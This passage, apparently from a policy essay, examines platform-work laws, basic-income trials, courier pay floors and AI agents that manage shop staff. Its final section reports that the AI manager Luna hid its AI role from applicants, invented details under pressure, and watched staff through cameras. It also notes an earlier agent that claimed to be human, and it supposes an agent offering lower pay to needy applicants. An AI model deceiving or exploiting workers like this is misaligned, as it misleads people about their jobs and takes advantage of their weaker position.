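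How much these articles protect workers depends on how courts and governments read them. De Stefano thinks a review must involve a person who can examine the facts and reverse the decision, since software that repeats its own calculation is not reviewing anything. He also argues that "suspension" can include quietly sending a worker fewer jobs, and that "unlawful" grounds can include arbitrary ones. The first reading fits the text well. The other two are weaker, because Article 17 does not mention reduced access to work, and a government could argue that a ground is unlawful only if some other law forbids it. De Stefano discloses that he assisted the workers' side in the negotiations. The workers' and employers' spokespersons agreed on Articles 15 and 17 in private, so the official record contains little evidence of what they meant.

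Both employers and worker advocates have criticised the convention. When negotiations began in 2025, employers' representatives wanted a non-binding recommendation, partly because platforms and national laws differ so much. Worker advocates regret how much the final text leaves to governments. For example, it entitles self-employed platform workers to the same social security as other self-employed people, which De Stefano points out may be very little. Employers are right about the variety, but phrases such as "appropriate measures" already let governments adapt the rules to it, and also allow a government to do almost nothing if it wants to.

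The convention binds only countries that ratify it. It comes into force a year after the ILO registers the first two ratifications, so it could not take effect anywhere before mid-2027. In December 2026, Simet and Bacciarelli were still urging European governments to ratify it.

### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, is more detailed. Its main rule on status is a rebuttable presumption of employment, which works in three steps:

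1. A worker, her representative or a public authority points to facts showing that the platform directs and controls her work.
2. The law then presumes that she is an employee.
3. The platform can escape this only by proving that she is not.

The presumption matters most when the evidence is unclear. A courier may know that her orders stopped coming after she refused a few, but only the platform can show why. She might otherwise lose for lack of proof, but the presumption means the platform has to disclose its records or risk losing.

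The presumption is weaker than it sounds, because each country's law and practice determine which facts count as direction and control. The European Commission originally proposed listing five signs of control and applying the presumption when any two were present, but governments did not agree to that test. Countries also do not have to apply the presumption in tax, criminal or social security cases. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, the Commission estimates that platforms wrongly classify one in five of their workers as self-employed, but how many of those workers benefit from the presumption will vary by country.

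Some platforms avoid employing couriers by hiring them through other firms. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) discusses this problem in German food delivery and supports a call from the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's state governments, to make platforms employ couriers directly. The directive requires only that countries give subcontracted workers the same protection, if necessary by making both the platform and the subcontractor liable.

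The directive's rules on software protect self-employed people as well as employees. A platform's automated systems may not process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or collect data while she is not working or offering to work. They may not try to infer her health, migration status or union membership, or predict whether she will organise. These bans apply even if she agrees to the processing. Data protection rules already make an employee's consent hard to rely on, and the directive goes further by removing the company's other justifications too.

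Only a human may restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give the worker written reasons, and if she asks it to review the decision, it must reply within two weeks.

The Dutch fine against Uber shows that some automated deactivations were already unlawful before the directive. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022, when Uber's software could suspend drivers for suspected fraud. The older data protection law restricts fully automated decisions but allows some, including those a person has explicitly consented to, as long as she can ask for a human to step in. The directive has no such exception for deactivation. That seems right, because a driver who needs the app would consent to almost anything to use it.

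Platforms block workers by mistake often enough to make review worthwhile. Simet and Bacciarelli write that nearly a third of the Texas platform workers in Human Rights Watch's survey had lost access to an account at least once, and that platforms later cleared nearly half of them. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but even a much lower error rate would matter to people who cannot earn while they wait for a decision.

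### Four countries out of 27

A directive tells governments what their national laws must achieve, and they had until 2 December 2026 to comply with this one. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that all the others missed it. Haász (2026) identifies the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and says Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft law.

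EU directives do not directly bind private companies, even after the deadline, so a courier in Berlin cannot simply rely on the directive in a dispute with a private platform. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Pfeiffer*, the case about the Red Cross ambulance workers, that German judges must interpret existing German law to fit a directive as far as they can. If the law cannot be read that way, she may be able to claim compensation from the German state. The Court can also fine governments that are late, though the money goes to the EU and the fine does not restore her account. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistleblowers.

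Delay also puts existing workers at a lasting disadvantage. For contracts already running on 2 December 2026, the presumption covers only the period from that date, so it will not help a courier prove that she was an employee in 2025.

### California's "No Robo Bosses Act"

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies primarily on such a system, it must:

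- have a person corroborate the result
- drop the result if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it wrong or misleading
- tell the employee in writing that it relied on software and that a human checked
- describe, if she asks, the data about her that the software used

In a legal case, once someone shows that the employer used software to make the decision, the employer has to prove that it followed these rules or did not primarily rely on the software.

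The Act covers fewer people than its sponsors first intended. An earlier version also protected independent contractors, according to a California Legislature analysis. Late amendments replaced "worker" with "employee" and removed the references to deactivation, as the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. The Act therefore protects warehouse workers but almost certainly excludes Uber drivers and others whom Proposition 22 makes independent contractors, even though software more obviously manages the drivers. Proposition 22 does give these drivers a right to appeal when a platform ends their contract.

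Critics also doubt that a human has made a decision just because a human signed it. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), an online essay, cites an Amazon lawyer's 2018 statement that the company's system automatically generated warnings and dismissals for slow warehouse workers. Amazon replied that supervisors could override the system. The essay uses researcher Ben Wagner's term "quasi-automation" for processes in which people only rubber-stamp a machine's decisions.

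The Act's wording makes this a serious worry. In June 2026, the bill still required the reviewer to carry out an "independent investigation", according to another California Legislature analysis, but the final text lets the reviewer corroborate the result with the same data the software used.

Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing 100 people for being idle, but 20 of them were working and their scanners failed to record it. A reviewer who checks only the scanner records will see 100 idle people and confirm every dismissal. A reviewer who asks each person's supervisor might find most of the 20 mistakes. Both reviewers seem to comply with the Act, but by De Stefano's standard for Convention 193, the first has hardly reviewed anything.

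Still, a reviewer who looks at the records may notice that the software confused two employees or counted a hospital visit as idleness. The employer must also name someone the employee can contact, and having to answer her questions gives that person a reason to look more carefully. The review would be more useful if the reviewer had time, other evidence and no fear of disagreeing. The European directive comes closer to this by requiring platforms to employ enough trained people to oversee their systems, give them authority to overrule the software, and protect them from dismissal for using that authority. SB 947 makes a reviewer's objection binding, but has no specific protection for one whose objections displease her boss.

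Enforcement may also be weak. The penalty is $500 per violation, and employees cannot sue under the Act, so they depend on the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor to take up the case.

### Information, limits and exit

Some of these laws require that a worker be told what she is agreeing to, some apply whatever she agrees to, and some make it easier for her to refuse or leave.

| | Informs her consent | Overrides it | Protects exit or refusal |
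|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 22 | Contract must state the grounds for ending it | Minimum pay for time on a job | Contractor status only if she may refuse rides and use rival apps |
| Convention 193 | Notice of automated systems before she starts | Classification by facts; no deactivation on unlawful grounds | Right to leave serious danger |
| EU directive | How the software uses her data and behaviour | Presumption of employment; banned kinds of data; human decisions on deactivation | Right to take her ratings to another platform |
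| SB 947 | Nothing before a decision | No dismissal by software alone | Nothing directly |

The first column is blank for SB 947 because Newsom vetoed a similar bill in 2025. Fisher Phillips (2026), an American law firm that represents employers, notes that he objected to that bill's notice requirements. The new bill requires notice only after the employer has used the software. An employee can use that notice to learn why she lost her job, but it comes too late to help her decide whether to take it.

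The European right to ratings could make it easier to leave a platform. The courier who needed 40 weeks to make up for losing her ratings would be better off from the first day if the rival platform accepted them. However, the directive only requires the old platform to send the data. The new one may ignore it, though a platform short of good couriers would have a strong reason to use it.

None of these four laws bans individualised pay. But under the directive, a platform may not set Rosa's pay by inferring that she is ill or by tracking her when she is off duty. It must also tell her the main factors that determine her pay and how her behaviour affects them. She could learn, for example, that accepting deliveries that pay 9 leads to more offers at 9. The platform may still record which offers she accepts while she is working, which was enough for the software to find her lowest acceptable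 pay. Knowing how her pay is set will not help her much if she still cannot afford to refuse.

Discrimination law might help if the software regularly paid women less than men for the same work, even if nobody intended that. But Rosa and Eva are both women, and Rosa earns less because she has fewer options. Discrimination law does not generally treat having fewer options as a protected characteristic.

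## Is it better to regulate the job or to improve the alternatives?

The delivery firm's software set Rosa's pay at 8.50 an hour for work worth 20 because she could not afford to refuse. A government that wants to help her can forbid such low pay, for example with a minimum wage of 12, or it can make refusing affordable. If a cash payment or a better job elsewhere raised her reservation wage from 8 to 12, the firm would have to offer her about 12.50.

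When workers can afford to refuse bad terms, lawmakers do not need to foresee everything an employer might do wrong. Rosa could then turn down icy roads and late shifts as well as low pay. But this protects her only if she refuses or the firm expects her to, whereas a minimum wage binds the firm even if she accepts every offer.

### The power to say no

A basic income is a regular cash payment that everyone receives whether or not they work. The philosopher Karl Widerquist (2024), in *Why We Demand an Unconditional Basic Income*, defends it as a way to give people the effective power to accept or refuse "active cooperation with other willing people". A person has this power only if she can meet her basic needs without working for anyone, so the payment has to be enough to live on.

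In *Freedom as the Power to Say No*, Widerquist says that people who must work for someone else to meet their basic needs are "effectively forced laborers". The ILO would not call them that, because its definition of forced labour excludes pure economic necessity. Widerquist also treats the power to say no as a status that a person either has or lacks, so a payment that covers half of someone's needs would make their life easier without giving them that status.

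Cost is a serious objection to a universal basic income. Paying $1,000 a month to the more than 260 million adults in the United States would cost over $3.1 trillion a year, more than half of what the federal government collects. The net cost would be lower, because someone who receives $12,000 and pays $12,000 more in tax costs the government nothing. But taxes would still have to rise a great deal, and $1,000 a month does not cover rent and food in many American cities.

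The reciprocity objection is that people who could work should not live off the work of others. In *The Voluntary-Participation Ideal*, Widerquist replies that nobody proposes to ban trust funds, so the supposed duty to work applies only to other people's children. This shows that many critics are inconsistent, but a consistent critic could also support heavy inheritance taxes. A better reply starts from Hale's point about property law. If the law stops a person from growing food on land that others own, she can reasonably ask for something in return before anyone tells her to work for the owners.

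Some critics also fear that a basic income would subsidise low pay. This is a good objection to wage top-ups that people receive only while they work. Suppose a worker would need 10 an hour to take a job. If the government adds 3 for each hour she works, she will accept 7. A basic income does not have this effect, because she keeps it if she refuses the job. It could still lower pay in work that people enjoy, since a musician with money for the rent might teach guitar for less. *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) shows that economic theory does not settle the question, because in its models a basic income can shift the surplus from a job towards either the worker or the employer.

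### Higher unemployment benefits in Austria

If a worker and a firm split the surplus equally, her pay rises by half of any increase in what she could earn elsewhere. Economists often use a more realistic version of this bargaining model, in which unemployment is part of what a worker has to fall back on. Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues (2020), in *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, tested that version by measuring how the pay of people who already had jobs changed when four large reforms in Austria changed the unemployment benefits available to them.

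The model predicts that a $1 increase in benefits raises pay by between 24 and 48 cents. Jäger and colleagues estimated an increase of less than 1 cent and ruled out anything above 3 cents. The result also held for low-paid workers, for those likely to spend a long time unemployed, and for people hired out of unemployment.

This is strong evidence against the idea that making unemployment less frightening raises pay. Austrians who quit can claim benefits after a four-week wait, so the result does not simply reflect a rule denying benefits to people who quit. More likely, workers who ask for a raise threaten to join another firm, not to become unemployed. In Denmark, pay did rise when workers had former colleagues at firms that were hiring.

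Higher benefits may still help people in other ways, such as giving them time to look for a suitable job. They might also affect pay more where software tests what each worker will accept. An ordinary Austrian employer probably did not adjust a worker's wage to her benefits, but Rosa's firm would notice if she began to decline offers of 8.50.

### Cash for three years

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial by the American research organisation OpenResearch. The trial gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 randomly chosen people with low incomes, and $50 a month to a control group of 2,000. Participants lived in Illinois and Texas and had an average household income of $29,000, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. The AI company OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost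 $40 million in payments.

Recipients' income from other sources fell by about $2,000 a year compared with the control group. They received $11,400 a year more in payments, so they were about $9,400 a year better off. They worked one to two hours a week less on average. They were more likely to look for a new job, but Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of the jobs they held. Recipients reported greater well-being in the first year, but not after that.

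Many reporters concluded that the money had made people "less productive". Gerena (2024), in *How a Sam Altman-backed study into guaranteed income was widely misinterpreted*, disputes this reading, though he runs a charity that manages similar payments and so has an interest in the matter. The shorter hours are consistent with Widerquist's argument, since a parent who gives up a Saturday shift to be with her children has used her power to say no. The lack of better jobs among recipients is harder to reconcile with it. If a shortage of cash had been the main thing keeping them in bad jobs, three years of payments should have helped more of them find better ones.

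The German pilot was smaller. From June 2021 to May 2024, 122 people received 1,200 euros a month, and the researchers compared them with a much larger control group. Frankfurt School of Finance & Management, which took part in the research, says that almost 1,700 people participated in all, and that they were aged 21 to 40, lived alone and had net monthly incomes of 1,100 to 2,600 euros.

Bernhard and colleagues found no effect on whether people worked. They found a small shift towards part-time jobs, which could have been due to chance, and slightly more people enrolled in education or training. The broadcaster DW reported that significantly more recipients than non-recipients changed jobs, which would fit Widerquist's theory. However, the working paper, which used official records as well as surveys, found no effect on moves into or out of jobs, so DW's claim is doubtful. The pilot had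 only 122 recipients, so it could also have missed a modest change in pay.

Both trials are only partial tests of a basic income. A recipient who quits has to think about what she will live on when the payments stop. More importantly, employers have little reason to change what they offer when only a few workers receive the money. Suppose a firm pays each of its 100 couriers 11 an hour. If the cash makes two of them unwilling to work for 11, the firm can replace them. If everyone in town gets the cash and 60 couriers threaten to leave, the firm has to raise pay for all of them. The trials could not measure this effect or the effect of the taxes that a permanent basic income would require. The Austrian reforms are more informative about pay because they changed the law for large numbers of workers at once.

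### How a pay floor can create jobs

A minimum wage can raise both pay and employment if the employer has monopsony power. Such a firm hires too few people because it must raise everyone's pay to attract one more. A pay floor removes this extra cost. If the firm has to pay all its couriers 15 anyway, hiring another who is willing to work for 15 costs it only 15.

Take the firm that employs 100 couriers at 13.3 an hour, where the last courier's work is worth 20. Suppose that each extra courier adds slightly less, so that the work of the 140th is worth 16. With the same responsiveness to pay as before, a floor has these effects:

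| Pay floor | Couriers willing to work | Couriers worth hiring | Employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pay is 13.3) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 127 | 150 | 127 |
| 16 | 144 | 140 | 140 |
| 20 | 225 | 100 | 100 |
| 22 | 272 | 80 | 80 |

Employment rises until the floor reaches about 16. Above that, more people want the work than the firm wants to hire, and employment falls. At a floor of 22, it is lower than with no floor. A city has to set its floor without the figures in this table, because it does not know what couriers' work is worth to the firm.

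Delivery apps can let in more couriers than they need and leave them waiting, so the effect of a pay floor depends on whether the app has to pay for waiting time.

### New York pays for waiting

New York City began enforcing a minimum pay rate for restaurant delivery couriers in December 2023. The rate started at $17.96 an hour before tips and had reached $22.13 by July 2026, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Delivers More Than $100 Million for Delivery Workers Since January* (2026). The minimum an app must pay generally depends on the hours its couriers spend waiting as well as delivering, so idle couriers cost it money.

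The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Restaurant Delivery App Data* gives these weekly averages:

| | October to December 2023 | October to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per hour logged in, with tips | $12.12 | $22.28 |
| Hours waiting | 1,017,000 | 186,000 |
| Hours on deliveries | 861,000 | 888,000 |
| Deliveries | 2.67 million | 2.72 million |
| Average tip | $3.30 | $0.99 |
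| Couriers' total earnings, with tips | $22.8 million | $23.9 million |

Hourly earnings rose by 84%, but total earnings rose by only 5%. Total earnings per hour spent on deliveries barely changed, from about $26.50 to $26.90, so most of the rise in hourly earnings came from couriers spending less time waiting. The comparison understates the gain somewhat, because the rule was already in force for the last weeks of 2023. It also overstates the fall in waiting, because an hour that a courier spent logged in to two apps counts twice.

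The apps reduced waiting by limiting who could log in. Harger (2026), in *From Pickup Game to Starting Lineup*, writes that Uber Eats once reported more than 27,000 people on its New York waiting list. Harger works for Chamber of Progress, a tech industry coalition, and argues that the rule raised pay for some workers and reduced access for others. Some workers made the same complaint. A spokesperson for Justice for App Workers told City Limits that being locked out had essentially wiped out the benefit of the raise. Streetsblog (2024) reported that the city denied mass lockouts were happening but said some apps had begun to schedule couriers for shifts.

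The platforms told Fortune (2024) that they were cutting hours to reduce downtime, as the law encouraged. Their argument has some merit, because the city had predicted in its *Delivery Worker Study* (2022) that apps would use workers' time more efficiently, raising deliveries from 1.6 to 2.5 an hour. By late 2024 the figure was 2.53. But the rule does not excuse every exclusion. In January 2026 the city directed Uber to reinstate close to 10,000 workers, according to NYC CLC's *Major Victory for Delivery Workers* (2026).

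Uber Eats and DoorDash also moved the tipping option to after delivery. Between late 2023 and late 2024, customers' fees rose by $2.01 per order while tips fell by $2.31, so much of the new pay replaced tips. Since January 2026, the city has required apps to offer a tip at or before checkout. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Delivery apps tried to take away workers' tips* (2026) reports that the average tip rose from $1.18 to $2.29 within weeks, still below the $3.66 average before the apps moved the tipping option.

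By July 2026, couriers were earning $27.32 an hour including tips, and customers were placing 3.3 million orders a week, 700,000 more than in December 2023. The pay rule did not destroy the market, but orders might have grown faster without it.

### Seattle pays for deliveries

Seattle's rule took effect in January 2024. It required apps to pay couriers at least $0.44 a minute plus $0.74 a mile from when they accepted an order until they delivered it, with a minimum of $5 per order. Apps did not have to pay couriers for time spent waiting between orders.

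In *Delivering Higher Pay?*, An, Garin and Kovak (2025) compared 377 regular couriers who had worked in Seattle with 908 who had worked elsewhere in Washington State. For the Seattle group, Seattle's pay rule raised base pay by $4.09 per delivery and lowered tips by $1.51. Including other payments, total pay per delivery rose by $3.56, from about $10.40. But the couriers who kept working made 26% fewer deliveries a month. Their monthly earnings rose in the first month, then fell back to where they would have been without the rule.

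An and colleagues found no clear fall in the hours couriers worked. On the two apps with detailed records, the wait between deliveries roughly doubled, rising by about five minutes, and couriers drove further to reach the next order.

Part of the reason is that higher fees reduced orders, and the other part is that anyone could join. Suppose couriers make two deliveries an hour at 10 each and earn 20 an hour. If the rule raises pay to 12.50 per delivery, they earn 25 at first. More people then log in, until each courier gets only 1.6 deliveries an hour and earns 20 again. In Seattle, within three months of the rule taking effect, people who had started after it were making most of the deliveries in the sample.

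The data end in July 2024 and come from an earnings-tracking app that perhaps a tenth of drivers use. The effect could change if the delivery companies stop fighting the law. Uber Eats and Instacart removed tipping at checkout in Seattle, and An and colleagues suggest they may have done so partly to turn drivers against the law.

The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Seattle's App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance (SMC 8.37), the First Report* (2026) uses records from all 92,801 couriers on the five largest platforms. They averaged $15.98 an hour online after expenses, or $19.98 with tips, and completed orders grew by 3.2% between the first halves of 2024 and 2025. But the city has no such records from before the rule, so this growth does not show that the rule helped. According to *Seattle Report Says Gig Pay Law Lifts Delivery Worker Earnings*, DoorDash claims that its Seattle drivers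 earned over 20% less per hour in 2024 than in 2023, but a simple comparison between years cannot separate the rule's effect from other changes either. The best evidence available is the comparison with drivers outside the city, which suggests that regular couriers neither gained nor lost much.

New York and Seattle face the same trade-off. If a city makes apps pay couriers for waiting, the apps will limit who can log in, but if it makes them pay only for deliveries, new couriers will make the waits longer. Like Favor's guaranteed hourly pay, New York's system suits couriers who live on the income, provided the app lets them log in, though occasional couriers may prefer Seattle's.

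### Platforms that workers own

Couriers or drivers can also own the platform. The Drivers Cooperative, which began offering rides in New York in 2021, belongs to its drivers, and CoopCycle is a federation of bicycle-delivery cooperatives that share software. Members can read the pay formula, vote on it, and remove managers who abuse it. This addresses the unchecked power that worries critics of algorithmic management. It would also satisfy Vrousalis better than a raise, because no separate owner profits from the workers' dependence.

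A worker-owned cooperative still has to compete for customers with platforms that have more drivers, shorter waits and money for discounts. If customers will pay only 10 for a delivery, the members cannot pay themselves 12. They also have to decide whether to admit everyone who applies and share out the orders, or to keep newcomers out and protect their own earnings.

### Which remedy for which problem?

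The best evidence that better alternatives raise pay comes from laws that make it easier to change jobs. Oregon's limits on non-compete clauses raised hourly wages, whereas higher unemployment benefits in Austria did not. A government does not always have to choose between regulating a job's terms and improving the alternatives, because limits on non-compete clauses do both. Europe's rule that workers can take their ratings to another platform is similar.

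Cash is more useful than regulation to someone who needs to leave at once. A courier whose manager harasses her may not be able to wait for an investigation, but she can quit tonight if she has next month's rent. Cash also reaches self-employed people whom minimum-wage laws don't cover. It does much less for a migrant whose visa ties her to one employer, or for a worker who does not know that the dust she breathes is harmful, so they need rules about visas and dust.

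A pay floor helps workers who would accept almost anything, because it protects them even if they would not refuse lower pay. But it cannot make a firm hire them. A courier on Uber's waiting list would gain nothing even if the minimum rose from $22.13 to $25. Firms will also look for savings in whatever the rule leaves out, as the apps did with tips and waiting. Bieber's view that the underlying problem is weak bargaining power is therefore a reason to combine a floor with support for people who cannot get the work.

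## What would fair terms require when an AI system is the manager?

On delivery apps, people design the rules that software applies to couriers. But at Andon Market, a small gift shop in San Francisco, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) called Luna wrote the staff rules, chose the staff and set their pay. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude models and uses a bank card, email, a phone line and the shop's security cameras.

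The startup Andon Labs, which tests how well AI agents run real businesses, opened the shop in April 2026. It signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, gave Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026).

Luna, an AI agent that runs a San Francisco shop, advertised for shop workers on Indeed and other job sites and invited 20 candidates to phone interviews. Leib (2026) reports in *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* that the founders only watched. Luna rejected some applicants who knew a lot about AI because they had no retail experience, but sometimes offered people the job after about three minutes.

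The advertisement did not say the manager was an AI. RetailWire quotes Luna's reasoning that disclosing this would "confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Luna told applicants the truth if they asked directly, and some found out when they asked it to turn on its camera, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

It hired three people. Felix Johnson got $24 an hour and two women got $22, all without health benefits. The city's minimum wage was then $19.18. Luna said Johnson earned more because he had more experience. Andon Labs legally employs all the staff and, according to blooloop's *Andon Market*, promises "guaranteed pay, fair wages, and full legal protections".

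### Late for 17 of 23 shifts

Luna wrote an employee handbook shortly before it hired anyone. Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late.

Luna no longer had the handbook in its memory. TechFeed says Luna recorded only six of the late arrivals and let the other eleven pass. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the employee also bought snacks on the company card after Luna had withdrawn its permission. Another time, the employee said they were going to the store, and Luna replied "STOP" because nobody else was minding the shop.

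The dismissal in August went through five steps:

1. Andon Labs' staff told Luna to search its memory for the handbook and think about whether the employee was "really the right fit".
2. Luna found the rules but proposed only a verbal warning.
3. The staff pointed out that the employee had already had several formal talks and a written warning.
4. Luna went through the full record and recommended dismissal. As an alternative, it suggested a final written warning and two weeks to improve.
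5. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the employee.

Andon Labs thinks this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). That description gives Luna a lot of credit, since its operators asked a leading question and then challenged its first answer. A human junior manager would probably have taken the hint. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human boss would have acted much sooner.

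Andon Labs also ran the same case three times on each of seven AI models. Four recommended dismissal every time and one never did. More capable models tended to recommend dismissal more consistently, but the employee in the case had a very poor record, so this is not evidence that they would treat a good worker harshly.

### What it was like to work for Luna

Soon after the shop opened, Johnson said Luna checked in often and used a kind tone, although its choice of stock was "very all over the place". He relies on a housing voucher to stay in San Francisco and thinks technology booms have mostly harmed the city. When asked how that fitted with working for an AI, he laughed and said life was full of double standards.

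After the dismissal, an employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". Losing a colleague had not unsettled him, and he was more worried that the shop was not making money. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that workers called having an algorithmic boss "nauseating" and "disgusting", but it does not name them or explain what they disliked, so their complaint is hard to assess.

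The job was easy partly because Luna forgot its own rules, and staff could not count on that lasting. Luna also watched them through the cameras and, according to Moneywise, updated the handbook when it saw someone using a phone during a quiet period. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) counts this surveillance as a harm to the workers. A human manager might also have noticed the phone, but could not have watched staff throughout every shift.

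Some workers mind having software judge them even if it treats them well. The information systems professor Jason Thatcher and colleagues found that people resist when companies give bots authority over them (University of Colorado Boulder, 2026).

### A café in Stockholm and painters from Yelp

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, managed by an agent called Mona. To hire a barista, Mona advertised the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the café has passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities.

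Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. It then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the baristas explained that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas put its stranger purchases, including 6,000 napkins, on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame". Few people would dare mock a human boss this way. In Hirschman's terms, these workers have some voice, perhaps because Mona takes no offence and its owners want to hear about its mistakes.

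The baristas agreed to work there, but Willison (2026) objects that such experiments waste the time of people who never agreed to take part. For example, Mona sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to correct its own orders, and the police had to return a permit application that included Mona's sketch of a street it had never seen.

Other people work for AI agents for only a few hours. Luna found painters through the review site Yelp, gave them instructions by phone and paid them when they finished. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan while using a contractor website's country menu. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in early 2026, lets AI agents book people directly for errands and other physical tasks.

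Andon Labs' promise to its employees does not cover a painter Luna hires for a day. If Luna refuses to pay, the painter has to find out who owns the agent before she can claim anything. Finding the owner was fairly easy with Luna, which had a shop with an address, but could be very hard when the client is an anonymous account on a marketplace.

### Who is responsible for what Luna does?

Andon Labs is responsible for how Luna treats the staff, because it chose Luna's goal, gave it power over them and can overrule it. The owners of a delivery app are responsible for what its software does in much the same way. A blog post in Luna's name, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, claims that Luna owns the outcomes and that if the shop fails, "it's my failure". But Luna cannot pay damages or serve a sentence, and it would not fall behind on rent if it lost its job.

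Ferguson's account of exploitation applies to employers who ought to have known that they were gaining unfairly, so a company could not excuse itself by saying that it did not know what its AI agent was doing. The Canadian legal approach to unfair bargains in Heller's case against Uber seems better suited to AI managers than the stricter English one. The English approach requires guilty knowledge, which a company could avoid by leaving the bargaining to software and never reading the transcripts.

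The company should also be responsible for what the agent says. In a phone interview, Luna told a reporter that the shop sold tea, then admitted by email that it did not. Luna added that it tends to make up plausible details "under conversational pressure". Job interviews involve such pressure too. If Luna had invented a promise of health insurance, an applicant would have had no way to tell, so the company should have to honour the promise or compensate them.

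Staff talk to Luna through the messaging app Slack, and Luna refers problems it cannot solve to humans it calls "the Board". Someone with a complaint about Luna needs a way to reach those humans without going through it, and the humans need to be willing to act. Ynet says Andon Labs steps in only when Luna makes an illegal or unethical decision, so decisions that are merely mistaken could go uncorrected.

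Workers will not always complain, even about illegal decisions. Luna once approved a schedule of seven working days in a row, which may have broken California's labour law. A worker who wanted the money would have had no reason to object, so the company has to check the schedule itself.

### Does hiding the AI spoil consent?

Saying nothing about the AI is harder to judge than lying about it, because employers leave a great deal out of job advertisements.

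Luna kept quiet because it expected the truth to put off good applicants. That is the best argument for disclosure, since it implies that applicants would care. Suppose a woman can earn 24 an hour at a shop like Luna's or 23 at a bookshop with a human manager, and would give up 2 an hour to avoid having an AI boss. If she knows the shop's manager is an AI, that job is worth 22 an hour to her and she chooses the bookshop. If she doesn't know, she takes the shop job and is worse off by the equivalent of 1 an hour.

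It matters a great deal when she finds out. If she learns the truth in the interview, she has lost about an hour but can still make an informed choice. If she finds out on her first morning, after turning down the bookshop, she has already agreed to a job she would have refused had she known. Staying would not prove that she now accepts it, because the bookshop job may be gone. Johnson knew by the time he spoke to reporters and seemed content to stay, so his case is not a strong example of spoiled consent.

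Relying on applicants to ask whether the manager is an AI is also risky. Anthropic describes an earlier shopkeeping agent, built on Claude, that claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. An applicant who asked that agent whether it was an AI might have been told it was human.

### Could an AI manager find out who will accept less?

The delivery firm's software had to make Rosa a series of offers to find out how little she would accept. An agent that interviews people could find this out much faster, by asking how soon they can start or using what they say about why they need the work. California bars employers from asking applicants about past pay, but lets them use that information if an applicant volunteers it.

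Suppose a shop is willing to pay 26 an hour. One applicant mentions that she is behind on her rent, and the agent offers her 20. Another mentions a rival offer of 23, and the agent offers him 24. The agent was told to keep costs down, not to exploit poor people, but one way to keep wage costs down is to pay less to whoever is least able to refuse.

Luna probably did nothing like this. It paid well above the minimum wage and was lenient about lateness, and Ynet reports that the business's balance fell to $61,200 in about five months. The women's lower pay should be examined more closely, but with only three employees, nobody can tell from the figures whether experience was the real reason.

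Petersson expects this leniency to disappear, because companies increasingly train models "to be more ruthless and follow goals". He has a commercial interest in the subject, since his company earns its money by testing such agents, and Barmann calls the shop a marketing tool. Still, his worry does not depend on an AI intending to hurt anyone. A more capable version of Luna could pursue the same goal of making a profit by using what applicants tell it more effectively.

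### Eight requirements

The conditions for valid consent, fair terms and a real option to leave suggest eight requirements for jobs with an AI manager. This list is the author's synthesis, and no single law contains all eight.

| Requirement | Mainly protects | Did Andon Market meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of the AI's role before people apply | Consent | No |
| A named legal employer | Consent and fair terms | Yes, for shop staff |
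| Guaranteed pay | Fair terms | Yes, for shop staff |
| Notice of changes | Consent and exit | Doubtful |
| Refusal without penalty | Consent | Apparently, because Luna was lenient |
| Reasons and human review | Fair terms | Partly |
| Records a worker can take with her | Exit | No sign of it |
| No use of inferred need to set pay | Fair terms | No sign of a breach |

**Disclosure** may deter some applicants or force an employer to pay more to attract them. If it has to offer a wage of 25 instead of 24, the extra 1 compensates people for something they mind. The company should write the notice and list in it the decisions the AI makes. A statement that "the manager is an AI" would not cover human bosses who ask a chatbot whom to dismiss. Fortune (2025) says few companies have coherent guidelines for this practice.

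**Naming the legal employer** places little burden on an honest company beyond liability for its agent's mistakes. Marketplaces would have to identify the person or firm behind each agent, which some clients would dislike. They could let clients stay private if the marketplace itself accepted liability for unpaid work.

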